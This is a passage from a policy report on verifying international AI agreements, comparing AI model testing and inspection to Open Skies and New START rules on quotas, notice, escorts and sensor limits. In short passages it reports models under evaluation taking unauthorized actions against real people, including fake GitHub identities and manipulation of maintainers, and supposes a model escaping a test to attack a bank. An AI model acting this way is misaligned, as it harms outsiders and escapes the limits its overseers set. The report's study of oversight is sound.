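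The companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting in August, but the administration decided not to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the discussions. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, and that, according to a source, it doesn't clearly define either condition. The June order lets the government classify the benchmarks it uses to decide which models count, and leaves that decision to the director of the NSA. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and even the developer's employees may face limits on using it.

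Two gaps in the framework matter for verification. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. A review at that point would miss internal prototypes like the one in the Hugging Face break-in. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These include the Chinese models that most worry the US government, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

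Both supporters and opponents of stricter AI regulation have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favors light regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime." Secrecy is also a problem for diplomacy, because a foreign government can't judge whether American companies are effectively supervised if it can't read the rules.

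### Testing with allies

The United States and Britain signed an agreement in April 2024 to develop tests for advanced models together. That December, their institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, covering its skills in hacking, biology and software development. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses this kind of exercise to distinguish collaboration, in which countries do the work together, from coordination. Countries coordinate when they endorse the same goals and pursue them separately, as 27 nations and the European Union did in a 2024 statement in Seoul.

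A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its pilot exercise, teams from several countries ran the same kinds of tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its tendency to make up facts that were not in a given text, and its abilities in different languages. Bucknall and colleagues note that the teams used two existing software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

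The institutes learned more from the pilot about testing than about Llama. Small differences in method could change the results, and so could the techniques engineers use to make a large model cheaper to run. Two teams could therefore test nominally the same model and get different scores without either making a mistake.

In a later exercise, the network tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of automatic graders both varied by language and by type of harm. The graders did not always agree with human reviewers. OpenAI had run into a similar problem when its grader misjudged Claude's answers.

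The governments that tested models together are friendly and had no reason to cheat, yet they still found it hard to get comparable numbers. Between rivals, conflicting results could cause a diplomatic incident. A developer accused of crossing a capability limit could run the same test with slightly different settings and publish a lower score. The parties would have to agree on the prompts, the software, the grader and the exact version of the model before they could base a limit on a test.

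Testing can also do harm. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards disabled and access to the internet. According to Nolan, the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to manipulate the people who maintain software there. The institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviors and began building better network controls. GitHub confirmed that the activity broke its terms of service.

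Britain and the United States could resolve this incident as allies. If an American model had attacked real software maintainers while a Chinese government laboratory was testing it, officials in Washington would probably have asked first whether the attack was deliberate.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

AI first became a topic at summits between American and Chinese leaders in 2023, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. The two governments held a dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November they agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

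The next agreement came during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026. Economic officials had met in New York beforehand to discuss sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Its stated purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits," according to the fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

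China's State Council published nearly the same text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The promises match, except that the Chinese version calls the subject AI and places the next exchange "in November 2026," where the American version has "by November 2026."

The promises are modest, and the fact sheet does not define what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that as late as mid-November, no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance."

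On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release." He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Afterwards, Bessent emphasized one guardrail, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends the 2024 promise beyond nuclear weapons, but it is just as hard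 to check. Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer made a decision or merely approved one that a machine had already made.

None of these agreements gives the United States or China a right to examine the other's models, so neither government can test the other country's unreleased models. Through Bessent's exchange of best practices, each side would learn how the other tests models, but not the results.

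The incident channel has a different use, which is to keep an accident from being mistaken for a state attack. Suppose an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank. China might detect the attack and reasonably suspect the US government. A prompt call from Washington could prevent retaliation, but only if the developer notices the escape and tells the US government, and the government chooses to tell Beijing. An inspection regime is meant for cases where one of those steps fails or someone prefers to keep quiet.

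American and Chinese testers have unequal access to each other's models, though neither government negotiated this. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so American testers can download them and examine them from the inside without asking permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Chinese testers mostly can't do the same, because the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Open weights, like satellite photographs, don't reveal what a developer keeps in-house, and a Chinese company can stop publishing weights whenever it likes.

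### What the dialogue could have covered

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, proposed a more ambitious agenda. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the governments for five things:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing development;
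- a working group on how each side uses testing and restrictions to control the pace;
- a declaration that both sides should publish research on aligning and controlling AI;
- a joint statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control of AI.

The governments delivered the first, at least on paper, and promised another meeting, which is part of the third. The missing definition may be the most important omission, because without one, each side can decide for itself which incidents are worth a call.

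The think tank took the phrase "genuine security threat" from a post by the state broadcaster, China Central Television. Observers widely read the post as setting out China's conditions for talks. In it, the broadcaster asked the United States to distinguish real threats from mere technological competition, and insisted that it first show that any rules apply equally to its own companies. The broadcaster argued that Washington should investigate companies like Anthropic and subject them to third-party audits before asking China to restrict its models.

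This is a demand for equal treatment, much like the one that gave Soviet inspectors a post in Utah. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has already mostly met the current demand. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier models from January 2028. The government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for weeks. The federal framework left Chinese open-weight models alone, so American models arguably faced tougher American rules than Chinese ones did.

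That argument is only partly convincing. The post also called for the United States to make the rules public, but the main federal rules are secret. A state audit law that takes effect in 2028 won't reassure anyone in Beijing in 2026 either. The United States could easily improve its position by publishing the framework, without waiting for China to agree.

According to the same analysis, China also floated "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is closer to mutual inspection than anything the governments have announced, though the phrase doesn't specify whose models they would test or who would see the results. The American side had made a weaker suggestion, that companies in both countries police themselves and share information about cyberattacks. Bessent publicly doubted going further. "We can't pause," he said on September 8, "because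 the Chinese won't pause."

### What rivals can safely share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site to try out the measuring equipment before a treaty relied on it.

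Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas of AI safety with the same properties. For each of four kinds of work, they asked whether collaborating would make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage. The table gives examples of each kind and some of the dangers they identified.

| Joint work | Example | Dangers between rivals |
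|---|---|---|
| Verification | Showing how much compute a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about chips or security systems; a partner plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | A government bends the standard to favor its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing test software or a computing cluster | A partner tampers with it or uses it to build stronger models |
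| Evaluation | Testing models for hacking skills | Testers reveal secrets about weapons or defenses, or methods that get more out of a model |

They judged verification and protocols to be easier for rivals than infrastructure and evaluation. They based their case for verification on the difference between checking a claim and discovering something new. Discovering what data a company used to train a model could reveal valuable secrets. Confirming that the company used a particular dataset it has already declared reveals much less. They compared this to Open Skies, where the observing party flies with certified sensors of a set resolution.

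The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't always hold. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that some mathematical methods for proving how a system behaves could uncover properties its developer didn't know about. An inspector who enters a data center to confirm the number of chips may also see how the owner protects them. Two governments that build a verification tool together could each hide a weakness in it. To address this, Bucknall and colleagues propose developing such tools in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

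Evaluation is more awkward, even though governments already do it with their allies. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to get the best performance out of it, and their techniques may also make the model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step," a simple instruction that greatly improved results on many tasks. Someone trying to build a model with dangerous skills can also use tests for those skills as a target. Rivals could avoid much of this by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model gives false or biased answers, but those tests wouldn't cover the capabilities they fear most.

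So if Bessent's exchange on testing goes into detail, the United States and China may have started with one of the harder areas. A definition of an incident would be easier to share, and they need a common one anyway for their hotline to work.

### The case against sharing

Skeptics doubt that China would give as much as it got. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, made a general version of this argument before the September summit. It warned that stable relations would serve Beijing more than Washington if they restrained American responses while Chinese pressure continued. It wanted the United States to judge stability by whether China stops coercive behavior rather than whether the leaders keep talking.

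The argument is stronger for AI because the United States is ahead. Tanner and colleagues report that a United Nations scientific panel found the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If each country opened one laboratory to the other, China would probably learn more. American officials also accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, so they have reason to ask what a Chinese tester would do with extra access. Even the Center for American Progress, which wants more cooperation, accepts that the United States should guard its proprietary technology because of China's record of taking foreign companies' intellectual property.

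It makes an exception for research on aligning and controlling AI. It argues that a country gains little by keeping such techniques secret, since a rival without them might build a model that nobody can control. The United States might benefit from publishing this research even if China published none, provided Chinese developers used it to make their models safer.

Bucknall and colleagues caution that some safety techniques also improve performance, so publishing all alignment research could help a rival compete. One example they cite is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This objection applies less to verification research, because a method for proving how much compute went into a training run doesn't obviously help anyone train a better model.

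Better tools won't resolve a deeper disagreement over how much protection the American lead in AI provides. Bessent called the lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Anyone who agrees has reason to oppose verification even if it leaks nothing, because verification is meant to make limits possible, and the United States might lose its lead under those limits. Those who worry more about losing control of AI think the lead offers little protection, since the accident could happen in an American laboratory. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports them, at least about where accidents can start.

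### Who has a right to inspect

None of these government arrangements is a reciprocal inspection regime by the standard of the INF Treaty. Under CAISI's agreements, the government examines the company, and the company gets feedback but no right to examine the government's systems. The same is true when Britain tests an American model.

Joint testing by allies is more balanced, since the institutes work as equals and can compare their results. But when the American and British institutes tested o1, they were both inspecting OpenAI rather than each other. The network's exercises on open-weight models didn't require anyone's permission, so they mainly helped the institutes share and improve their methods.

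The US–China dialogue is reciprocal in form, because both governments accepted the same duties to exchange views, send warnings and perhaps compare testing methods. But if Beijing doubts a warning from Washington, or suspects that Washington withheld one, it has no right to send inspectors.

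## Equal access: quotas, notice and escorts

Members of the Open Skies treaty have a right to inspect one another that Washington and Beijing lack. The treaty specifies how often each member may use this right, how much warning it must give, and who may accompany the inspectors. The original members ranged in size from Russia to Luxembourg, so giving them all equal access required calculating quotas.

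### How the quotas work

Article III of the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) lets each state fly over another as many times a year as the other may fly over it. Each state also has a passive quota, the total number of flights it must accept, and an active quota, the total it may carry out. The active quota can't exceed the passive one, so no state can inspect others more often than it agrees to let them inspect it.

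The passive quotas are in an annex, *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*. The United States accepted up to 42 flights a year, and Russia and Belarus, which joined as a single group, accepted up to 42 between them. Seven countries, including Germany, Canada and Ukraine, accepted 12 each. Norway accepted 7, Spain 4 and Portugal 2. *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (Graef, 2020) points out that the quotas roughly follow the size of each country's territory. The fit is very rough, since Canada is larger than the United States but has the same quota as Italy. The annex also limits the length of each flight. A flight over Russia could cover up to 6,500 kilometers, but one over Hungary can cover only 860.

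Another rule prevents any one country from using all the flights allowed over another. The number of flights a state may make over another state is limited to half of its own active quota or half of the other state's passive quota, whichever is smaller, rounded up. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the example of Spain, which has a quota of 4, so no country can fly over it more than twice a year.

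Countries can also rearrange their quotas. A state can transfer flights to another member if the country to be overflown agrees. Two or more states can form a group and trade active quotas among themselves or take a single joint quota, as Russia and Belarus did. If the group only trades quotas, states outside it can shift some of their flights from one group member to another, as long as the total doesn't rise.

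The United States had the same rights to flights as Russia and Belarus, but the two sides received different numbers. In the first distribution, the annex gave the United States eight flights over Russia and Belarus, and gave those two countries four over the United States. Presumably each side could claim as many flights as the other but didn't have to. The United States also shared one flight over Ukraine with Canada, which brought its total to nine, far below its ceiling of 42, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*.

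The first distribution is also hard to reconcile with the cap. Germany received four flights, three of them over Russia and Belarus, although a cap of half would have allowed only two. The negotiators must have based the cap on the most flights a country could claim, not the number it had that year. A treaty between AI companies should specify which number its cap is based on.

By 2017, Open Skies flights were balanced between Russia and the other members as a whole, but not between Russia and the United States. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, reports that Russia made 42 flights over 28 NATO countries that year, only seven of them over the United States, while the United States made 16 over Russia and Belarus. NATO members had agreed not to fly over each other, so they had more flights to use over the countries that worried them.

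The members review the active quotas every year. If they can't agree on a country's share within three weeks, its share from the year before should continue. This rule didn't prevent deadlock in 2018, when Georgia refused to approve any distribution that included a Russian flight over its territory, because Russia had recognized two breakaway Georgian regions as independent states. Nobody made an observation flight from January until at least November, when Spitzer was writing. AI developers would need a fallback that takes effect without anyone's approval.

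### New START's simpler quota

New START, which expired in February 2026, had only two parties, so it could use a much simpler rule. According to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at sites with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two, at sites with only non-deployed ones.

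New START allowed 18 inspections, compared with 28 under the 1991 START treaty, but each Type One inspection combined two kinds of visit that START had counted separately, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. There were also fewer sites to inspect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) compares 18 inspections for 35 Russian sites with 28 inspections for 70 sites in four former Soviet countries. If each Type One inspection counts as two, New START allowed 28 inspections for 35 sites, twice the old rate. A quota is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many sites there are and what inspectors can do at each one.

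The two sides didn't always use their inspections at the same rate. By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had carried out 14 and Russia 12, according to the State Department table *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. An unused inspection can still be useful because the other side has to be ready for it. Edward Warner, who represented the defense secretary in the negotiations, told senators that inspections would deter cheating because each side knew the other could uncover false reports (testimony quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*).

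### One flight by the clock

Suppose that, before Russia left the Open Skies Treaty, a Swedish team planned to land at Kubinka, near Moscow, at noon on a Thursday. Article VI required at least 72 hours' notice, so Sweden had to notify Russia and all the other members at the same time, by noon on Monday. The notice identified the aircraft, the people on board and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. Russia had 24 hours to acknowledge it.

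After the team landed, Russian inspectors could examine the aircraft for up to eight hours, including with X-ray and ultrasound equipment. They checked that it carried only permitted equipment and that its sensors matched the ones members had certified. Sweden could send escorts to watch the inspection.

The Swedish team also had to submit a mission plan with its route. If it did so at 4 p.m. on Thursday, Russia had until 8 p.m. to accept the plan or propose changes. Russia could object because of weather, the condition of an airfield, or a conflict with the treaty's rules, but its changes could not close any part of the country to observation. If the two sides still disagreed at midnight, Sweden could decline to fly and keep its quota.

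The flight normally could not begin before 4 p.m. on Friday, 24 hours after the team submitted the plan. It had to end by noon on Monday, 96 hours after the scheduled arrival. Before the team left, both sides signed a report covering the route, the weather and the use of each sensor. Sweden then had seven days to send the report to all the other members.

The treaty also protects the host from too many flights. A country doesn't normally have to accept more than one at a time, and members can't plan more than 16 flights over it in a quarter. If two members want the same dates and can't agree, they draw lots.

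Russia would have had three days' notice of an Open Skies flight, but only one day's notice of the area it would cover. The Congressional Research Service (2016) notes that 72 hours gives a host time to suspend sensitive exercises. Spitzer adds that the final day is enough to cover up sensitive equipment, though anything left in the open stays visible. Open Skies flights are therefore better for monitoring airfields, ports and missile sites over years than for detecting activity that lasts an afternoon.

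New START allowed less warning. An inspection team could give as little as 32 hours' notice and name the site only after it arrived in the country. The host then had an hour to stop moving missiles and anything large enough to hide one.

An AI company could halt a training run or copy a model elsewhere well within 72 hours. But that much notice is mainly useful for checking who is coming, and it doesn't have to reveal what they want to see. Developers could exchange the inspectors' names 72 hours ahead and identify the data center an hour ahead. Inspectors could also ask for the records of a randomly chosen month. Short notice would matter less for these records if the company had already deposited a sealed copy with a third party.

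### Monitors and borrowed aircraft

The host also sends people on the flight. If the observing party brings the aircraft, the host can normally put two flight monitors and an interpreter on board, plus another monitor for each station that controls the sensors. They can walk around the aircraft, enter the cockpit, listen to the radio and take notes on how the sensors work. The chief monitor can alert air traffic control if he or she thinks the aircraft is leaving its route in a way that endangers the flight.

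An AI company would probably want its own monitor in the room while a rival tested its model. The monitor would help the company notice if the tester strayed from the agreed questions. The company would also learn what its rival was worried about, which the rival might prefer to keep secret.

The host can instead insist on supplying the aircraft (the "taxi option"). This removes the fear that the visitors have hidden something on board, but the host might then provide bad cameras. The treaty therefore generally requires the host to provide every permitted type of sensor at the maximum permitted capability. The visitors can inspect the sensors before the flight and direct or operate them during it.

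In AI, the inspected company would almost always provide the system for testing, because it would be very reluctant to let a rival take its weights away. This is like the host country supplying the aircraft under Open Skies, and it is roughly what happened in 2025, when OpenAI tested Claude through Anthropic's public API. That is adequate for studying a product, but an inspector looking for a violation would also need to know that the model being tested is the one the company actually uses. A regime modeled on the Open Skies rules could let inspectors examine the setup first and then run the tests themselves.

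The host also has some say over who comes. Each member gives the others a list of up to 400 people who may take part in flights, and any country can reject a name within 30 days. An AI company might use a similar right to keep out the researcher who would learn the most from a visit. That could be reasonable, but if the company rejected every competent inspector, its rival's quota would be worthless.

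### States without an aircraft

The right to inspect is of little use to a country without access to a suitable plane. In 2020, according to Graef, only nine of the 34 members had certified aircraft, and one of those, Bulgaria, had stopped flying. The others could lease an aircraft, ask the host to supply one or join another country's flight.

Between 2002 and 2019, European countries and Canada made 57 flights aboard the American aircraft, and the United States made 89 shared flights over Russia, Belarus and Ukraine on European aircraft. Sharing aircraft saved money and helped even the United States, the richest member, use its quota.

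Ten countries, including France, Spain and Norway, jointly owned a pod of sensors that they could attach to a Hercules transport plane. After the group dissolved in 2013, only France and Canada continued to operate the pod.

The American aircraft was especially useful over Siberia because it could fly more than 6,000 kilometers, while aircraft such as Sweden's and Romania's could fly less than 3,000. When the United States announced that it would leave, the other members kept the right to observe Siberia but lost the easiest way of doing it. Russia later left too, so the problem no longer mattered. The treaty still has 32 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*.

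### Four developers

Imagine that four AI developers, A, B, C and D, adopt the Open Skies rules. Their quotas are 5, 4, 3 and 2 inspections a year, and each developer's active quota equals its passive one. They could divide the inspections like this:

| Inspecting developer | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Visits to D | Total carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
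| B | 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | – | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 2 |
| Total accepted | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 14 |

Every pair matches. For example, A inspects B twice and B inspects A twice. The totals match the quotas in both directions as well.

Half of each quota, rounded up, is 3 for A, 2 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. The limit for any pair is the smaller of its two numbers, so A and B may inspect each other twice, as may A and C, while D may not inspect anyone more than once. All six pairs are within the cap.

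This is the only division that uses every inspection and obeys the cap. A can reach five only by going to the limit with each rival (2 + 2 + 1), and the other numbers then follow. As a result, C and D never inspect each other. If each inspected the other once, A and B would each have to inspect the other three times to use all the quotas, and the cap forbids that. Larger quotas or more developers would usually leave more room to bargain.

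### The chance of finding a violation

How much would these inspections accomplish? Suppose a developer declares *N* sites, *v* of them contain a violation, and inspectors visit *k* different sites at random. The chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − C(*N* − *v*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

Here C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* sites from *N*, and C(*N* − *v*, *k*) is the number of those choices that miss every violation. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing them all.

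If one of A's 20 sites has a violation and inspectors visit five sites a year at random, they have a 25% chance of finding it in one year. If the violation continues and they make a fresh random choice each year, their chance of finding it within three years is about 58% (1 − 0.75³). If two sites had violations, the chance of finding at least one in a single year would be about 45%.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes a similar calculation for New START by Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists. If Russia put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, ten random inspections would have about a two-thirds chance of finding one. If it did so on 20%, the chance would be about 90%. These chances are higher partly because Oelrich considered cheating large enough to matter militarily. That would have to involve many missiles, whereas a dangerous AI project might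 need only one site.

Whether 25% is enough depends on what happens to a developer that gets caught. A developer that cares only about its expected gain would be deterred for a year if it stood to lose more than three times as much by getting caught as it would gain by getting away with it. Losing access to rivals' sites might not be a big enough penalty, but losing customers or a government license could be.

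The calculation also assumes that the three rivals coordinate their visits and believe each other's results, which gives them a 25% chance of finding the violation each year. A accepts five inspections, but only two are B's. If each rival trusts only its own staff, B's chance of finding the violation is 10% a year and D's is 5%. If all three choose sites without consulting one another, they may visit the same place twice, and the chance that at least one of them finds the violation is about 23%.

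An inspector must also recognize a violation. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory training material on nuclear material accounting, counting items can reveal a missing one, but catching a substitution may require a measurement. Similarly, counting the chips in a data center wouldn't reveal what they were computing. If inspectors had an even chance of recognizing the violation once they reached the right site, a 25% chance of detection would fall to 12.5%.

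The most serious problem is that a cheater may change what there is to sample. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) treats inspection as a game because the inspected side may tamper with the items before the inspector chooses among them. If a company keeps its forbidden project at an undeclared site, these inspections have no chance of finding it. The formula is therefore useful only when the parties have some other way to check that the list of declared sites is complete.

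Inspectors can also improve their odds by visiting only sites with enough compute for the forbidden work. If only eight of the 20 sites have enough, five visits among those eight would give inspectors a 62.5% chance of finding it. They could also avoid repeating sites, which would let them cover 15 of the 20 in three years and give them a 75% chance of finding a violation that stayed in one place. But a developer would know which sites the inspectors had finished with, and might move the work there. It would probably be better for inspectors to favor new sites while leaving some chance of returning to any site they have already visited.

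### Are equal numbers fair?

The same number of inspections gives much less assurance about a large developer than a small one. If A had 60 sites instead of 20, its five annual inspections would have only about an 8% chance of finding a single violation in one year, and 23% over three years. D accepts only two inspections a year, but if it has four sites, its rivals would have a 50% chance of finding a single violation in that year.

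Raising A's quota from 5 to 15, the number needed to restore the 25% chance, wouldn't help, because the cap would still limit B, C and D to five inspections of A between them. The matching rule also limits inspections of A. B can't inspect A more often unless A gains the right to inspect B more often, and B may not have enough sites or staff for that.

The developers could give up equal numbers of visits, but A might then refuse to join. Keeping the numbers equal and letting each visit cover more would probably be easier. New START did this by combining two inspections in one, and Open Skies allows longer flights over larger countries. If each visit to A covered three of its 60 sites, five visits would cover 15, and the chance would be 25% again.

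Equal numbers of visits can also be an uneven exchange when one developer is far ahead, because the leader gives away much more. D might learn how to build a better model by visiting A, the leader, while A might learn nothing new from visiting D.

The United States was in a somewhat similar position under Open Skies. Its satellites could take pictures at least as good as those from the flights, whereas Spitzer notes that countries near Russia without their own satellites valued the flights mainly for their images. The United States still stayed for 18 years after the treaty took effect. It had other reasons to take part, such as helping its allies and keeping up contact with Russian officers. A leading AI company might likewise accept an uneven exchange of information if it wanted to slow down and needed assurance that its rivals were slowing down too.

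Reducing the number of visits to the leading developer would be a bad way to protect its secrets. Its violations are likely to matter most, because it is closest to whatever the agreement is meant to prevent. Limiting what inspectors can learn from each visit would protect its secrets without making it the hardest company to check.

Small developers have the opposite difficulty, because they may lack the staff to use their inspection rights. METR sent six people to Anthropic alone. D might not be able to spare that many to inspect A and B, and it would still have to receive inspectors from both. Some Open Skies members accepted this imbalance. Spitzer writes that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg let others observe them but did not fly missions themselves, because they valued the cooperation itself. An AI company with commercial secrets to lose would probably be less willing to accept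 such an arrangement.

The cap would prevent D from transferring its inspection of A to C, because C would then have four inspections in total, three of them of A, and the cap would allow only two of A. D has two better options under the treaty. It could send one or two people with another developer's team, since Open Skies lets an observing party include other members' personnel. Or C and D could form a group with a joint quota of five, which would give them three inspections of A and two of B. The drawback for C is that A could then use all three of its inspections on C and none on D.

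### Should developers pool their inspectors?

The developers could go further and hire one team to inspect all four companies. If each inspection took four days, the 14 in the example would take 56 days a year, which one team could manage. The companies would not each have to find and train inspectors, and D would get the same expertise as A. The team could also plan its visits to avoid accidentally inspecting the same site twice. Fewer outsiders would see each company's secrets, and none of them would go back to work for a rival afterward.

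But a pooled team would remove much of what makes reciprocal inspection attractive to rivals. B would no longer have its own employees inspecting A's sites, and it would lose the kind of leverage the two governments had at Votkinsk and Magna.

Separate teams may also catch more violations. Suppose three teams visit the same site, and each has an even chance of recognizing a violation. If their errors are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will recognize it. A single team that visits three times may make the same mistake each time, and a company that wanted to deceive or influence its inspectors would need to succeed with only that team.

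Funding could also become a problem. The dissolution of the ten-country sensor group suggests that members may stop paying for something they own together, and the largest developer might end up paying for most of the team that inspects it.

A handful of developers would probably do best to pool equipment, training and scheduling, with each company keeping at least one inspector of its own on visits to its rivals. Small companies could then take part cheaply without relying entirely on someone else's judgment. Open Skies similarly lets a state that borrows a third country's aircraft put its own representatives on board.

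## Limits on what inspectors may see

A rival's inspector could easily learn more on a visit than the agreement is meant to reveal. The members of the Open Skies Treaty had this problem with aerial photographs, and solved it by limiting how sharp the pictures could be while leaving each member's whole territory open to flights.

Soviet negotiators first wanted to close some areas for national security reasons. They also asked that planes stay at least 10,000 meters above nuclear power plants, chemical plants and densely populated areas. According to *Open Skies*, a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, even the Soviet Union's allies did not support closing areas, and the negotiators dropped the idea.

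### Four kinds of sensor

Article IV of the *Treaty on Open Skies* permits four kinds of sensor and limits the detail each may record. If the limit is 30 centimeters, objects less than 30 centimeters apart should blur into one.

| Sensor | Finest detail allowed | Strengths and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Optical cameras | 30 centimeters | The best pictures, but only in daylight and clear air |
| Video cameras | 30 centimeters | The crew can watch the picture during the flight |
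| Infrared scanner | 50 centimeters | Shows differences in heat by day or night, but not through clouds |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 meters | Works at night and through clouds, but is too coarse to pick out vehicles reliably |

The Soviet Union would accept only optical cameras and a radar with a resolution of ten meters. Western governments wanted more, including infrared scanners for the dark northern winters.

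With cameras limited to a resolution of 30 centimeters, an analyst can tell a car from a truck and a truck from a tank. A government that fears an attack mainly needs to know whether a neighbor is gathering tanks near the border, and the pictures can show that. They reveal very little about a tank's armor or electronics, so the neighbor keeps its technical secrets.

Every sensor must also be commercially available to all members, so any of them can buy and study the same model, and a rich country can't bring a secret instrument. Covers block the sensors on the way to and from the observation flight, and the crew can't remove the covers because they open only from outside the plane. The host checks the covers when the plane arrives and before it leaves. The crew also can't transmit pictures to the ground during the flight. UNIDIR explains this rule as a way to stop anyone from using the pictures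 to aim an immediate attack.

### How flying height enforces the limit

A camera records finer detail the closer it is to the ground, so one that stays within the limit at 3,000 meters may exceed it at 1,000. Members therefore certify a minimum height for each combination of camera, lens, film and filter.

UNIDIR describes the procedure. The plane flies at least five times over a target painted with pairs of black bars on a white background. On the German target, the widest bars were 50 centimeters across and the narrowest 6.25. Ten inspectors from different countries examine the negatives, and each picks the narrowest pair that still looks like two separate bars. The organizers discard the highest and lowest readings and average the other eight. They then calculate

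minimum height = average of *H* × (30 / *L*) × (0.4 / *K*)^0.45

Here *H* is the plane's height in meters on one pass, *L* is the inspectors' reading in centimeters, and *K* is a measure of the contrast in the picture. The members set a standard contrast of 0.4 because bars are easier to tell apart at higher contrast.

Suppose the plane flies at 2,000 meters and the inspectors can distinguish bars 25 centimeters wide at the standard contrast. The camera is too sharp at that height, so the minimum height is 2,000 × 30/25, or 2,400 meters. If the contrast is 0.5 instead, the bars are easier to see than at the standard contrast, and the minimum falls to about 2,170 meters.

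Each country must declare the minimum flying height for every sensor, according to an annex in the text published by the Government of Canada. The crew also records the plane's height with the pictures, so anyone studying them later can check whether it flew too low. If a member suspects a sensor no longer matches the certified one, the plane's owner must fix any mismatch and, if asked, demonstrate the sensor in flight.

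The limit is a nuisance in cloudy weather, when a plane has to fly low to see anything. Some teams used filters that blurred the picture so they could fly lower. One filter let the ten-country group's panoramic camera operate at 786 meters, rather than only above 3,800 meters.

Even this careful procedure was imprecise. The treaty's commission used an unusual definition of resolution, in which 30 centimeters equals about 60 by the ordinary standard, and many participants were disappointed with the pictures they would get. In practice, members tolerated anything from 25 to 35 centimeters. At a joint trial in 2001, a German target and a French one gave minimum heights that differed by 20% because their bars were spaced differently.

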